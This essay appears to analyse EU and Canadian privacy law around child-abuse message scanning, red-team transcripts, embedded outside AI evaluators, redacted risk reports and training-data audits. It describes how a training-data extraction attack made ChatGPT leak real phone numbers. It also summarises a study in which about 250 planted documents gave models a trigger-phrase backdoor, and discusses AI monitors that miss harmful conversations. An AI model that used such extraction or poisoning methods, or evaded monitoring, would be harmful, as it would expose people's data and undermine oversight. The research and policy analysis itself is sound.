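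Talks with the Council, which represents the member states, failed on 16 March. In *Did the EU Parliament really vote not to protect children online?* (2026), EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, blames the Commission for leaving less than four months for a process that usually takes at least a year, and the Council for refusing all of the Parliament's safeguards. In *EU Failure on Child Safety* (2026), the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images and gets them removed, blames the Parliament's position. On 26 March the Parliament rejected the Commission's proposal by 311 votes to 228 (*Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive*, 2026), and the exemption expired a week later.

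Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap announced that they would keep scanning voluntarily, according to The Star's *EU warns urgent to patch legal gap on online child sex abuse* (2026). Meister reported that companies now relied on other grounds, such as the Digital Services Act and their own terms and conditions. Neither ground is very solid, because the Digital Services Act leaves the ePrivacy Directive in force, and terms and conditions bind only the people who accepted them. The other party to a message may use another service and not have accepted them. Tar (2026) reported in *Platforms face EU legal ‘gray zone’ to continue scanning for child abuse* that the four companies faced a growing risk of legal challenges.

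In late June the member states moved to revive the exemption. Euronews' *EU countries move to revive temporary message-scanning regime, but it could backfire* (2026) warned that this might derail the talks on a permanent law. The proposal went to Parliament for a second reading, where opponents need an absolute majority to reject or amend the Council's text. That was 360 votes at the time, so the 311 votes that had defeated the extension in March would no longer have been enough.

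According to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026), members voted on 9 July to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages from the exemption, including any that a service encrypts only later. The Council accepted this, and the new exemption applies until 3 April 2028. The encryption limit was the only one kept of those the Parliament had wanted in March. Companies may again search everyone's unencrypted messages for new abuse images and grooming.

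### Two gaps with different results

Scanning lacked an exemption twice, from December 2020 until August 2021 and from April to July 2026. NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights* (2026) says the clearing house's reports concerning the EU fell by about 58 per cent during the first gap. Supporters of the exemption cite this figure more often than any other.

Nothing similar had shown up in Germany by late June 2026. The BKA had warned of a drastic decline before the exemption expired, but Meister found that the agency was still receiving more than 500 NCMEC reports a day, compared with an average of about 560 in 2024. The BKA said that the numbers had fallen slightly, that they regularly fluctuate, and that it could not yet link the decline to the lapse.

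One company's decisions probably explain much of the contrast between the two gaps. In December 2020 Facebook stopped scanning European users' private messages, while Google, Microsoft, LinkedIn, Roblox and Yubo continued. Facebook had sent NCMEC more than nine in ten of the reports it received from companies worldwide that year, so its decision alone could explain most of the fall in reports. In 2026 Facebook's parent company, Meta, was among those that kept scanning. Neither gap isolates the effect of the law, because companies responded to the same legal position in opposite ways.

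Encryption makes the comparison harder still. The Commission's evaluation gives these NCMEC figures for the EU:

| Reports concerning the EU | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reports | 1,503,431 | 1,343,857 | 950,817 |
| From chat, messaging and email services | 1,015,200 | 831,700 | 344,200 |
| From social media and gaming platforms | 325,800 | 351,700 | 393,500 |
| Reports of grooming | 7,691 | 32,303 | 106,069 |

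Reports from chat, messaging and email services fell by 59 per cent between 2023 and 2024, even though the exemption was in force throughout. Total reports fell by about as much in the first gap. NCMEC attributes the wider decline partly to messaging services that adopted end-to-end encryption and stopped looking for abuse material. A comparison of spring 2026 with spring 2023 would therefore show a steep fall that had little to do with the lapse.

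By 2024, dedicated messaging and email services accounted for only 36 per cent of EU reports. Social media and gaming platforms accounted for 41 per cent. Their reports cover built-in chats as well as public posts, which companies can scan without an exemption. A complete halt to scanning private messages would now show up less clearly in the totals than it did in 2021.

The German figures cover less than three months of the gap and only one country, which received about a fifth of the EU's reports in 2024. They would barely change if a small company switched off its grooming detection without announcing it. But they make it unlikely that the lapse caused a fall in reports as large as the one in 2021, at least in Germany.

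### What the Commission could not establish

What the police can do with the reports matters more than how many there are, but the evidence on this is poor. The Commission concluded that the data were insufficient to determine definitively whether the exemption was proportionate, though it saw no signs that the exemption was disproportionate. It also wrote that thousands of children had been identified in the period it reviewed and that voluntary reporting appeared to contribute significantly to protecting children.

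Member states reported about 22,500 identified victims for 2024, but 19,344 were in Germany, whose statistics include cases unrelated to the internet. Austria counted only children identified through NCMEC reports, and it identified six that year from more than 18,000 reports. Sweden and Estonia were the only countries to confirm that their conviction figures came solely from NCMEC reports. Sweden had 123 such convictions in 2022, 95 in 2023 and 14 in 2024, though the 2024 figure may not be informative because trials take time.

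The Austrian figure leaves out some possible benefits of scanning. A report may stop an offender without identifying a victim, or lead to a child in another country, and removing an image spares the person in it from having it circulate further. But the Commission could not connect convictions with reports, and companies did not tell it whether they used the least intrusive technology or had carried out the required impact assessments. Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament and a prominent opponent of scanning, argues on his website that legislators should not make an exception to fundamental rights permanent on such evidence. The lack of data is a failing of the companies and governments that should have supplied it, but it doesn't show that scanning is ineffective.

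### For and against scanning everyone's messages

The case for scanning is strongest where nobody else is likely to notice the abuse. A child may be too frightened or too young to tell anyone, and the Council says a company's report is often the only way to uncover it (EUbusiness, *EU Council renews interim measure to detect child sexual abuse online*, 2026). ECLAG (2026), a coalition of child-rights organisations, argues that reports fell in the first gap because companies detected less abuse, not because less occurred. Thorn writes in *A new child safety gap in Europe and why it matters everywhere* that European restrictions can also affect children elsewhere, such as when someone in Europe watches the livestreamed abuse of a child in the United States.

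IWF also explains that hash matching is no longer enough because people can use generative AI to make new abuse images, whose hashes are not in any database. NCMEC's reports involving generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024. Databases of known images also depend on someone finding each image first. The Parliament's March version would have let companies use new material that a user or a trusted organisation had flagged, but it would have ended automated searches for other new material.

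EDRi argues that searching the messages of people whom nobody suspects is disproportionate under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, however serious the crime. Germany's data protection authorities took the same position in April. In *Anlassloser Massenüberwachung durch Chatkontrolle endgültig eine Absage erteilen!* (2026), their Datenschutzkonferenz urged legislators to abandon mass surveillance without suspicion in the permanent law.

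IWF argues that scanning is not mass surveillance, because software looks only for specific indicators and people see only what it flags. This is a good answer for hash matching but a less convincing one for classifiers, which can wrongly flag a teenager's intimate pictures or messages and lead a stranger to look through them. Donata Vogtschmidt, a member of the German parliament quoted by Meister, makes this complaint about reports that turn out not to concern a crime.

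Breyer instead proposes undercover police work against actual suspects and the systematic removal of publicly accessible material, as he told AFP in CP24's *EU renews online child sex abuse detection powers* (2026). Both would intrude on far fewer people, but neither would readily reach an adult who is grooming a child in a private chat and is not yet under suspicion. The Parliament's requirement of prior suspicion had the same weakness, as do warrants in cases like Tumbler Ridge, where only the company had seen the warning signs.

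A compromise would allow hash matching on all unencrypted messages and reserve classifiers for narrower cases, such as when an unknown adult contacts many children. The exemption already takes a similar approach to grooming, requiring companies to rely on objective risk factors such as a difference in age. The permanent law may not go much further. According to *An Uncertain Path Forward* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Freshfields, the Council's position would drop the Commission's original plan for compulsory scanning, make the voluntary exemption permanent, and require companies to assess and reduce the risk of abuse on their services.

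### Whether the rules cover chatbots

These confidentiality rules probably do not protect questions typed into ChatGPT or Claude. The directive covers messaging apps because the telecoms code counts them as "interpersonal communications services", through which a limited number of persons exchange information directly and those who start or join the conversation choose who receives it. A chatbot is not a person, and the company that runs it is the other party to the exchange rather than a carrier of messages between two others.

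The text of the 2026 exemption fits this reading. Its examples are internet telephony, messaging and webmail, and its risk factors for grooming assume two people of different ages. If the reading is right, a chatbot company that checks uploaded pictures against a hash database needs a lawful basis under the GDPR but no ePrivacy exemption. The lapse in April would not have affected such a company.

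The answer is less clear when a chatbot joins a conversation between people. In ChatGPT's group chats, users write to one another as well as to the model, which looks much more like a messaging service. OpenAI could argue that the code excludes services where such exchanges are only a minor, ancillary feature. An assistant that summarises someone's inbox processes emails that the directive plainly protects. The senders may not have agreed to this, even if the recipient has.

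If a court applied the directive to chatbots, much of the misuse monitoring that the GDPR now allows, subject to argument about retention, would become unlawful by default. The exemption covers only child sexual abuse, so a company could still look for abuse images, but it would need users' consent or a national law to monitor for stalking, planned shootings or attempts to build weapons.

### A prohibition with a temporary exemption

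The ePrivacy Directive expressly prohibits companies from scanning private messages between people without consent, though child-protection bodies describe the legal position differently. NCMEC wrote in April that platforms were "no longer able" to detect abuse material voluntarily, while IWF says that detection is not explicitly prohibited without the exemption. IWF is right that the directive does not mention child abuse, but the ban on monitoring messages without consent is general, and the legislature has stated that the GDPR does not override it. Regulators cannot remove such a ban by issuing guidance; that requires an EU law or a member state law made under Article 15(1) of the directive.

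Companies still had some choice in how they responded to the prohibition, as Facebook's opposite decisions in 2020 and 2026 show. Meta and other companies also chose to encrypt messages, and the 2026 exemption does not apply to those messages.

Even with the exemption in force, some uncertainty remains about the legal basis for scanning under the GDPR. Google told the Commission that it relied on vital interests and legitimate interests, while Microsoft and LinkedIn relied on the public-task basis, which requires a basis in EU or national law. EDRi doubts that any of the GDPR's legal bases permits scanning everyone's messages, and says that the German government advised German companies not to scan for this reason. The 2026 law requires the Commission to ask the EDPB for guidelines, which could settle at least this part of the dispute. The ePrivacy Directive probably doesn't prevent a chatbot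 company from scanning an ordinary conversation between one user and its chatbot, so a company that fails to check uploads for known abuse images could not easily blame the directive.

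## Red-team records and outside evaluators' access to user data

Red-teaming leaves a company with transcripts of attacks on its model. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work in their offices and check how safe their models are. The GDPR has no specific rule for red-team records or outside evaluators, so its general principles and its provisions on scientific research govern both.

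### Whose data a red-team record can hold

Suppose a tester in Dublin asks a chatbot to write a threatening letter to her former landlord and types in his name and street. The chatbot adds a stranger's phone number from its training data. The transcript now contains personal data about the tester, the landlord and the stranger, but only the tester knows the transcript exists.

Anthropic published a large early collection of such transcripts. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how 324 American crowdworkers tried to make chatbots say harmful things, mostly in conversations of one to four turns. At each turn the worker picked the more harmful of two replies, and at the end rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Anthropic used some of these choices to train safer models, and released 38,961 attacks so that others could study them and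 build filters.

The researchers also surveyed 115 of the workers about characteristics including ethnicity, sexual orientation and disability. They collected the data anonymously, so they could not examine whether a worker's background affected which attacks worked. This was a loss, because people from different groups may notice different failures. But linking the answers to the attacks would have created a file connecting each worker's sexual orientation with the worst output that worker got from a chatbot.

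The transcripts had less protection. The published file gives each tester an arbitrary number, which lets a reader collect everything one person wrote. About 50 workers produced roughly 80 per cent of the attacks, or some 620 conversations each. If one conversation mentions a town and another an unusual job, together they might identify the tester. Anthropic could not recall copies that others had downloaded.

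The GDPR probably did not apply to this American project, but it would apply to a similar one run from Dublin. A company there could rely on its contract with the testers to record their conversations. It would normally need their explicit consent for the survey, and consent is more likely to count as freely given if testers can choose "prefer not to say", as they could in the American project. The company would have to rely on legitimate interests to process data about people named in prompts, but it could usually avoid processing such data by telling testers to invent the names.

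### Private details that come from the model

Invented names are no help in testing whether a model reveals real people's details. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, ran such a test on several models, including the one then behind ChatGPT. They compared the output with nine terabytes of public web text and counted a match only if at least 50 consecutive tokens (words or parts of words) were identical.

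ChatGPT at first appeared to have memorised almost nothing, but the researchers then found an attack, specific to that model, that made it produce training text about 150 times as often. They recovered more than 10,000 examples for $200 in fees. Of 15,000 outputs they checked, 16.9 per cent contained real details from the training data, such as phone numbers and addresses.

Legitimate interests is the most plausible lawful basis for such a test. Finding a leak before criminals do is a legitimate interest, and the first result shows why milder tests may not be enough. A developer can plant invented details in the training data and see whether an attack recovers them, but outside researchers cannot do this with a model someone else trained. The balancing test depends largely on what the testers do with the details they find. If the details concern someone's health, Article 9 also applies. It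 has an exception for data that people have manifestly made public themselves, but this would not cover a diagnosis that a relative posted on a forum.

Lawyers disagree about whether a model itself contains personal data, but a transcript certainly does once the model has printed a stranger's phone number.

Developers want to repeat old attacks on new models, which could justify keeping a red-team record for years. They need the prompt, the model version and a way to recognise the same leak. If the model leaked a phone number, they rarely need the number itself and could store a hash of it instead. An ordinary hash gives little protection, because a computer can hash every possible phone number and look for the match. A keyed hash prevents this, since nobody can compute it without the secret key. It is still pseudonymised data for whoever holds the key, but keeping it for several years is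 much easier to defend than keeping the raw transcript.

**Whether to tell the person.** If the tester works for the developer, any duty to inform people falls on the developer. An independent researcher who decides what to collect is a controller. Article 14 of the GDPR normally requires controllers who get personal data indirectly to inform the people concerned within a month. They are exempt if this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, particularly in research, but must then protect people in other ways, such as by publishing a general notice. The exemption seems to fit 2,500 outputs full of fragments, since tracing the people involved would mean collecting more data about them. It fits a single leaked email address less well, because the researcher could write to that address.

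If the leak counts as a personal data breach, the developer would also have to notify the regulator, unless the leak was unlikely to put anyone at risk, and tell the people affected if the risk was high. The GDPR defines such a breach as a "breach of security", and it is debatable whether a model that repeats public web text has suffered one. Nasr and colleagues found the flaw on 11 July 2023, told OpenAI on 30 August and allowed 90 days before publishing. This is close to normal practice for software flaws, which is meant to give the company time to fix the flaw and does not require anyone to tell the people whose details leaked.

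### What the 2026 agreements let evaluators see

Outside evaluators used to receive little more than a model to test. The contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) also required them to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, still worked under such terms in June, when OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

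The autumn agreements go further. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team now has "employee-like access" to the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members use company equipment and internal tools, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) points out that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions.

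OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's list of what they may receive, depending on the evaluation. The list includes source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (saved versions of a model). He objects that this falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* likewise says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

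| Evaluator and company | What the evaluator may see | The company's power to redact | Users' conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and systems, much as an employee would | Can require redactions but cannot veto the report | Depends on which employees' permissions METR has |
| METR at OpenAI | Samples of checkpoints, test transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Can redact confidential information | Possible if the run used them |
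| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, relevant training data, evaluation results and flagged behaviour | Can request redaction of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Possible in the training data |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected evaluations, and transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs | Can request redaction of intellectual property and other non-public information | Not among the listed materials, but possible in training transcripts |

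Evaluators with employee-like access to Anthropic would not necessarily be able to read users' chats, because most employees cannot. METR's staff would presumably need the same approval as Anthropic's own reviewers to open flagged business conversations with Anthropic's most capable models.

OpenAI trains on consumer chats unless the user opts out, so an evaluator could see users' words in the training data. The monitoring records are more likely to describe OpenAI's own staff, because the first assessments focus on training and internal use. If an engineer pasted a colleague's performance review into an internal assistant and the monitor flagged the session, an outside evaluator might read the review.

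An evaluator's independence also complicates its position under the GDPR. An evaluator that follows the company's instructions can be the company's processor, covered by the company's lawful basis. METR is to set its own priorities within the run that OpenAI has chosen, which makes it look more like a controller for any personal data it examines. As a controller, it would need its own lawful basis and would have its own duties to the people in the records. OpenAI would also need to justify disclosing their data to another controller.

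Users should at least know that outsiders may read their chats. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, notes that in 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the organisation that collects people's data must tell them who receives it. The case concerned coded comments that an EU agency had passed to a consultancy. The court accepted that such data might not be personal data for a recipient who cannot identify anyone, but the agency still had to tell people about the recipient. An AI company could do this by listing safety evaluators in its privacy policy. An evaluator would find it harder to argue that the data are not personal, because people often identify themselves in chats.

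The embedded agreements are only weeks old, too recent for a regulator to have ruled on them.

### Redaction for privacy, security and business reasons

METR's October 2026 review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report shows how much withheld evidence can matter. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July, mainly because its models' abilities were limited. But examples missing from the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

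If an example comes from a customer's conversation, the company can usually protect the customer's privacy by removing the name, employer and town, and still show how the monitor failed. Some stories are so distinctive that the company has to remove the whole example.

In November, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason concerns commercial interests, and possibly safety, rather than data protection.

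Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and called exceeding two plausible, although it thought the estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The difference between the versions had no bearing on users' privacy, but it mattered for safety because METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

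If evaluators have the right to disclose that a redaction occurred, readers can learn that evidence is missing and how much it matters, though they still cannot check the evidence themselves. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, METR could state that no redactions had mattered to its conclusions except those it noted.

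These reasons for secrecy also expire at different times. A company can disclose a security flaw once it has fixed it, and commercial information loses its value as competitors catch up. Privacy protection lasts for as long as the data relate to an identifiable living person. OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts define information about its customers as confidential, but one excerpt ends the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets. Two years may be long enough for a product plan, but the GDPR would still protect information about a user's illness after that, whatever the contract said.

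### Whether safety evaluation counts as research

Article 89 of the GDPR requires researchers to use safeguards such as pseudonymisation, and to work with data that doesn't identify anyone where that would serve the purpose. In return, researchers get leeway on reuse and erasure and may store data for longer. EU or national law may also restrict people's rights to see or correct their data, or object to its use.

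The ban on using sensitive data covers research unless EU or national law provides a basis for the research use or another exception applies. German law lets researchers use such data without consent if their research requires it and their interests substantially outweigh those of the people concerned. An evaluator reading user conversations that contain sensitive data under another country's law might have no equivalent basis.

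Commercial evaluators' work can count as research under the GDPR, whose preamble gives the term a broad meaning that includes technological development and privately funded work. But the EDPB said in its 2020 guidelines on consent that a research project must follow the methodological and ethical standards of its field. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, suggested in the same year that research should aim to increase society's knowledge rather than mainly serve private interests.

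On this approach, METR and Transluce have a fairly good claim, since both are nonprofits that publish their methods and findings. Goodfire's claim is weaker because, although it will also publish findings, OpenAI describes its main task as monitoring and debugging training runs, mostly for OpenAI's own researchers. Redaction could weaken even METR's claim, because other researchers cannot test a conclusion if the company has removed most of the evidence for it. The GDPR does not specify how much a researcher must publish, and the EU is considering a wider definition of research.

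Government evaluators are public authorities, so they cannot rely on legitimate interests for their official tasks, which must instead be laid down in law. The AI Act does this for the European Commission, which may evaluate general-purpose models and appoint independent experts to help. An inspection to enforce the act is supervision, so the Commission would not need to call it research. A government institute that studies models and publishes the results might qualify as a researcher for that work.

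### Data rooms, redacted extracts and synthetic logs

In a secure data room, evaluators work on the company's premises or systems and cannot take copies away. OpenAI's assessors will work in this kind of environment. A data room greatly reduces the risk of leaks, but the evaluators still read the text, and the company controls what is in the room. Transluce's agreement partly addresses the company's control by letting Transluce report publicly what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

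Redacted extracts are easier to share, but redaction can remove too much or too little. In the New York Times case, the court called OpenAI's first heavily redacted sample of 20 million chats unusable. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges some sensitive information may remain in the anonymised chats its contractors review.

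Small extracts also cannot show what a monitor has missed. Suppose it overlooks ten harmful conversations in every million, as in the earlier example of misuse monitoring. An evaluator who reads $n$ random conversations has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one when

$$1-(1-0.00001)^n = 0.95$$

which gives $n \approx 300{,}000$. No small team could read that many chats, and nearly all of them would come from innocent users. In a data room, the evaluator could instead run its own detection software over the full records and read only the few hundred conversations on which it disagreed with the company's monitor. OpenAI proposes something similar for its business customers in Private Safety Processing.

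Synthetic logs, which a model writes to resemble real ones, need not contain anyone's data if their makers don't copy from real chats. They are good for checking that a monitor catches known kinds of attack, but they are poor evidence of how often it fails in practice, because their makers can include only the failures they have thought of. The withheld examples that changed METR's view of Anthropic's monitoring would have been hard to replace with invented ones.

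The best arrangement is probably to develop the tests on synthetic logs, run them on real records in a data room, and publish redacted extracts of the failures. Evaluators would still need a lawful basis for running the tests on real records, but they would read far fewer conversations than if they sampled at random.

### Uncertain access and chosen secrecy

The main legal obstacle to sharing users' conversations with evaluators is uncertainty. The GDPR does not specify whether an embedded evaluator is a controller or whether safety evaluation counts as research, and the answers affect the evaluator's lawful basis, its duties to inform people and how long it may keep results. The EDPB could settle much of this with guidance. Where neither consent nor a national research law covers the evaluator, the rule on sensitive data comes closest to an express prohibition.

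Most of the secrecy in the 2026 reviews looks like a company's own choice, because data protection law does not cover figures about research speed. Companies could make this clearer by stating whether each redaction is for privacy, security or commercial confidentiality.

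## Auditing training data: the Canadian investigation of ChatGPT

During a three-year investigation of ChatGPT, Canada's federal privacy commissioner and his counterparts in British Columbia, Alberta and Quebec asked to examine OpenAI's systems. OpenAI refused, citing security, confidentiality and operational reasons, so the regulators had to base their findings on the company's written answers, interviews with its staff and their own tests of the chatbot. They published the results on 6 May 2026 in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. In autumn 2026 OpenAI agreed to show outside evaluators some of its training data.

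### What the commissioners examined

The investigation began in spring 2023 and covered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI retired GPT-3.5 in July 2024 and GPT-4 in April 2025, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), so the findings came out after both models were retired. The commissioners did not assess later models, but they considered the safeguards OpenAI said it had added since.

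OpenAI told the commissioners that publicly accessible web pages supplied more than 99 per cent of the text for the first and largest stage of training. It had removed some kinds of site, such as those with pirated or adult content, but had kept social media and sites aimed at children. The commissioners concluded that the data "necessarily included" medical details, political beliefs and information about children. The sources make that a safe inference, but nobody outside OpenAI could check how much of this information the data contained.

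They also criticised OpenAI for releasing ChatGPT without measuring how often it was wrong about people. In OpenAI's general tests, GPT-4 was right 70 to 80 per cent of the time, and GPT-3.5 scored 19 percentage points lower on average. OpenAI later tested other models on questions about individuals, without web search, and their accuracy ranged from 15.5 to 70 per cent. It has since reported error rates below 4 per cent for a version of GPT-5, but on different tests.

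Such errors are one reason to audit training data. If a chatbot falsely accuses a man of bribery, it may have learned the accusation from a forum post or made it up. An auditor who can search the data has a good chance of finding out which. The company can filter out a bad source, but an invented claim needs a different remedy.

### Why the four regulators disagreed about consent

OpenAI argued that it had people's implied consent to train on information they had left publicly accessible online. All four regulators found that OpenAI had broken the rules on consent or on informing people. The federal, British Columbia and Alberta offices reasoned that much of the information was sensitive, that people had posted some of it about others, and that someone writing on a forum years before ChatGPT existed could not have expected this use.

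They disagreed about what should happen next. OpenAI had built a tool that masks names, phone numbers and other identifiers before training. After some tuning on similar examples, the tool found 98 to 99 per cent of the personal information in a public benchmark and wrongly flagged 3 to 6 per cent of the other text. The federal commissioner accepted that, with this tool and greater public awareness of AI, OpenAI could rely on implied consent for future models.

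The more specific laws of British Columbia and Alberta recognise unstated consent mainly where people volunteer information for an obvious or reasonable purpose, or receive a notice and don't object. Those two provinces' regulators concluded that OpenAI "has not obtained, and cannot obtain" consent for the scraped data used to train its models. Quebec's regulator found that OpenAI had not documented how people were informed or had consented.

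| Regulator | Consent | Keeping and deleting data |
|---|---|---|
| Federal | Breach, conditionally resolved | Breach, conditionally resolved |
| British Columbia | Breach, unresolved | Breach; no separate ruling on OpenAI's new policy |
| Alberta | Breach, unresolved | Breach; no separate ruling on OpenAI's new policy |
| Quebec | Breach, unresolved | Breach, unresolved |

"Conditionally resolved" means that the regulator will treat the matter as settled if OpenAI keeps its promises. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder* attributes the different outcomes to differences between the laws. Scassa (2026), in *Some Quick Thoughts on the Privacy Commissioners' Joint Report of Findings*, is more critical of the federal law. She thinks that implied consent here "moves closer to fantasy", and that the commissioner used it as a substitute for the GDPR's legitimate interests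 basis because Parliament has not enacted an equivalent.

The missing legal basis also affects auditors, who cannot ask millions of strangers for permission to search a data set for their words. In Canada, an audit therefore depends on the same stretched interpretation of consent or on a specific exception, such as the one for research.

### Why an auditor wants the original data

If a model gives accurate advice on growing a dangerous virus, its developer will want to know whether the model was trained on a laboratory manual that the filters should have caught, or combined facts from hundreds of harmless papers. The model doesn't store a list of its sources, and OpenAI told the commissioners that it has no record of which data changed which of a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its answers. The developer therefore has to start from the training text.

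An auditor looking for poisoned data needs the full data set even more. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed that about 250 planted documents could give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase triggers. The number was roughly the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger models were trained on far more text. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and the result may not hold for more harmful behaviour or for much larger models.

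A company might hope to delete most of the data and keep a random sample. If it kept one document in a thousand, the chance that the sample included any of the 250 would be

$$1-(1-0.001)^{250} \approx 22\%$$

If it kept one in a hundred, the chance would rise to about 92 per cent. But the sample would contain only two or three of them on average, among millions of ordinary pages, and an auditor would have little reason to notice them.

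Data protection law, however, weighs against keeping the raw data. The commissioners pointed out that huge collections attract thieves, and that OpenAI's raw data probably include pages that their authors have since corrected or taken down. The raw data may also contain material that OpenAI filters out before training, so an archive that is good for audits would hold more than the model learned from.

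### Keeping retired data sets for audit only

During the investigation, OpenAI had no retention schedule for its raw web data. It kept the data "as long as necessary to train successive iterations" of its models, and said this allowed it to repeat training runs on the same data with different settings, examine how the data had affected the results, and improve its filters. The commissioners found a breach because OpenAI had not set proper rules for keeping and disposing of the data, and had offered no evidence of the periodic reviews it said it carried out. They did not dismiss its reasons for keeping the data.

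OpenAI then adopted a formal policy. When it no longer needs a data set for training or for repeating experiments, it retires the data set to a restricted archive that a small group of employees can open. It keeps the retired data only as a historical benchmark, for example to show that past research was valid. The federal commissioner accepted that this may be reasonable for future data sets "collected lawfully", on four conditions:

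- strong protections keep the archived data out of model development;
- OpenAI moves a data set to the archive as soon as development no longer needs it;
- people keep their rights over any personal data in the archive;
- OpenAI regularly reviews whether it still needs each data set.

OpenAI agreed, and promised the regulators a report on its technical and organisational controls within six months, which meant by 6 November 2026.

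This is a workable compromise in principle. Most of the privacy risk from a live data set comes from its use in new models and from the number of people who can access it, and the archive reduces both. But the undertaking has several gaps as an arrangement for safety audits.

It covers only future data. It excludes the data behind GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 because the commissioners found that OpenAI had collected them unlawfully. The joint recommendations would bar OpenAI from training new models on information it had collected without consent, but would not require it to destroy the old data sets. In British Columbia and Alberta, it is hard to see how any data set scraped from the open web would count as lawfully collected, since the regulators there think OpenAI cannot obtain the consent it needs.

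The permitted purpose is also narrow. "Scientific integrity" clearly covers a researcher checking an old result, but it may not cover an investigator asking why a model still in use helped someone make a weapon. OpenAI could fix this by naming safety audits as a purpose. That would partly meet the objection of Quebec's regulator, which wants OpenAI to tell ChatGPT users specifically that it keeps data for historical reference or, failing that, to destroy or anonymise the data once it has served its purpose.

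OpenAI cannot fully meet the third condition. The company can reliably match data to a person only through a unique identifier, such as an email address or phone number. Someone with a common name may learn only that the name appears somewhere in the data. When OpenAI can find and delete a person's details, the archive no longer exactly matches the model's training data. This would hardly matter for most audits, and the company could record the date and source of each deletion without keeping the text.

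The undertaking also does not set an end date or give outsiders access. A sensible limit would be a fixed period after the last model trained on the data is retired, since an audit can protect fewer people once that model is no longer in use. Outside auditors could search the archive in a data room like those OpenAI's embedded assessors use.

Companies that do not want to keep all their training data could keep an inventory of web addresses, dates and file hashes. An auditor could use it to check whether a known document was in the data, but not to discover unknown ones, and many of the pages would have changed or disappeared by the time of the audit.

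### What follows from unlawful training in the EU

European regulators may also have to decide what happens to the model. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) states that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, and that one built to imitate a particular person's voice cannot be. Regulators must judge whether the chance of extracting personal data is insignificant, considering all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A model that only employees can access may therefore need less testing than one available to the public.

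If the developer trained the model unlawfully, the consequences depend partly on this test. The EDPB sets out three situations:

1. The model still contains personal data and the same company uses it. The regulator decides case by case whether the unlawful training makes the later use unlawful too. It counts against the company when the company relies on legitimate interests.
2. The model still contains personal data and another company uses it. That company should have made an appropriate check of how the developer trained the model. A bank could not ignore a regulator's published finding against its supplier, for example.
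3. The developer has made the model truly anonymous. The GDPR then does not apply to running the model, and the unlawful training does not affect its later use.

In all three, the regulator can still act against the original training. It can fine the developer or order it to erase the unlawful part of the data. If erasing only that part is impossible, the regulator can order the developer to erase the whole data set, the model or both, provided this is proportionate. It may consider whether retraining the model would solve the problem.

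In the third situation, a regulator could order the developer to destroy the data while the model stayed in service. This would protect the people in the data set, but anyone who later investigated the model would lose the best evidence. To avoid this, the regulator could first let an independent auditor search the data, or order the developer to restrict access to it for a fixed time. The opinion does not discuss such audits, though the principle of proportionality could allow them. Regulators would face this problem less often if the EU adopted a proposed lawful basis for AI training.

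### Why deleting a record does not change the model

A developer that deletes somebody's blog from its data set does not remove the blog's effect on a model that has already learned from it. Training changes the model's parameters in many small steps. In simplified form, each step is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\nabla L(x_t, w_t)$$

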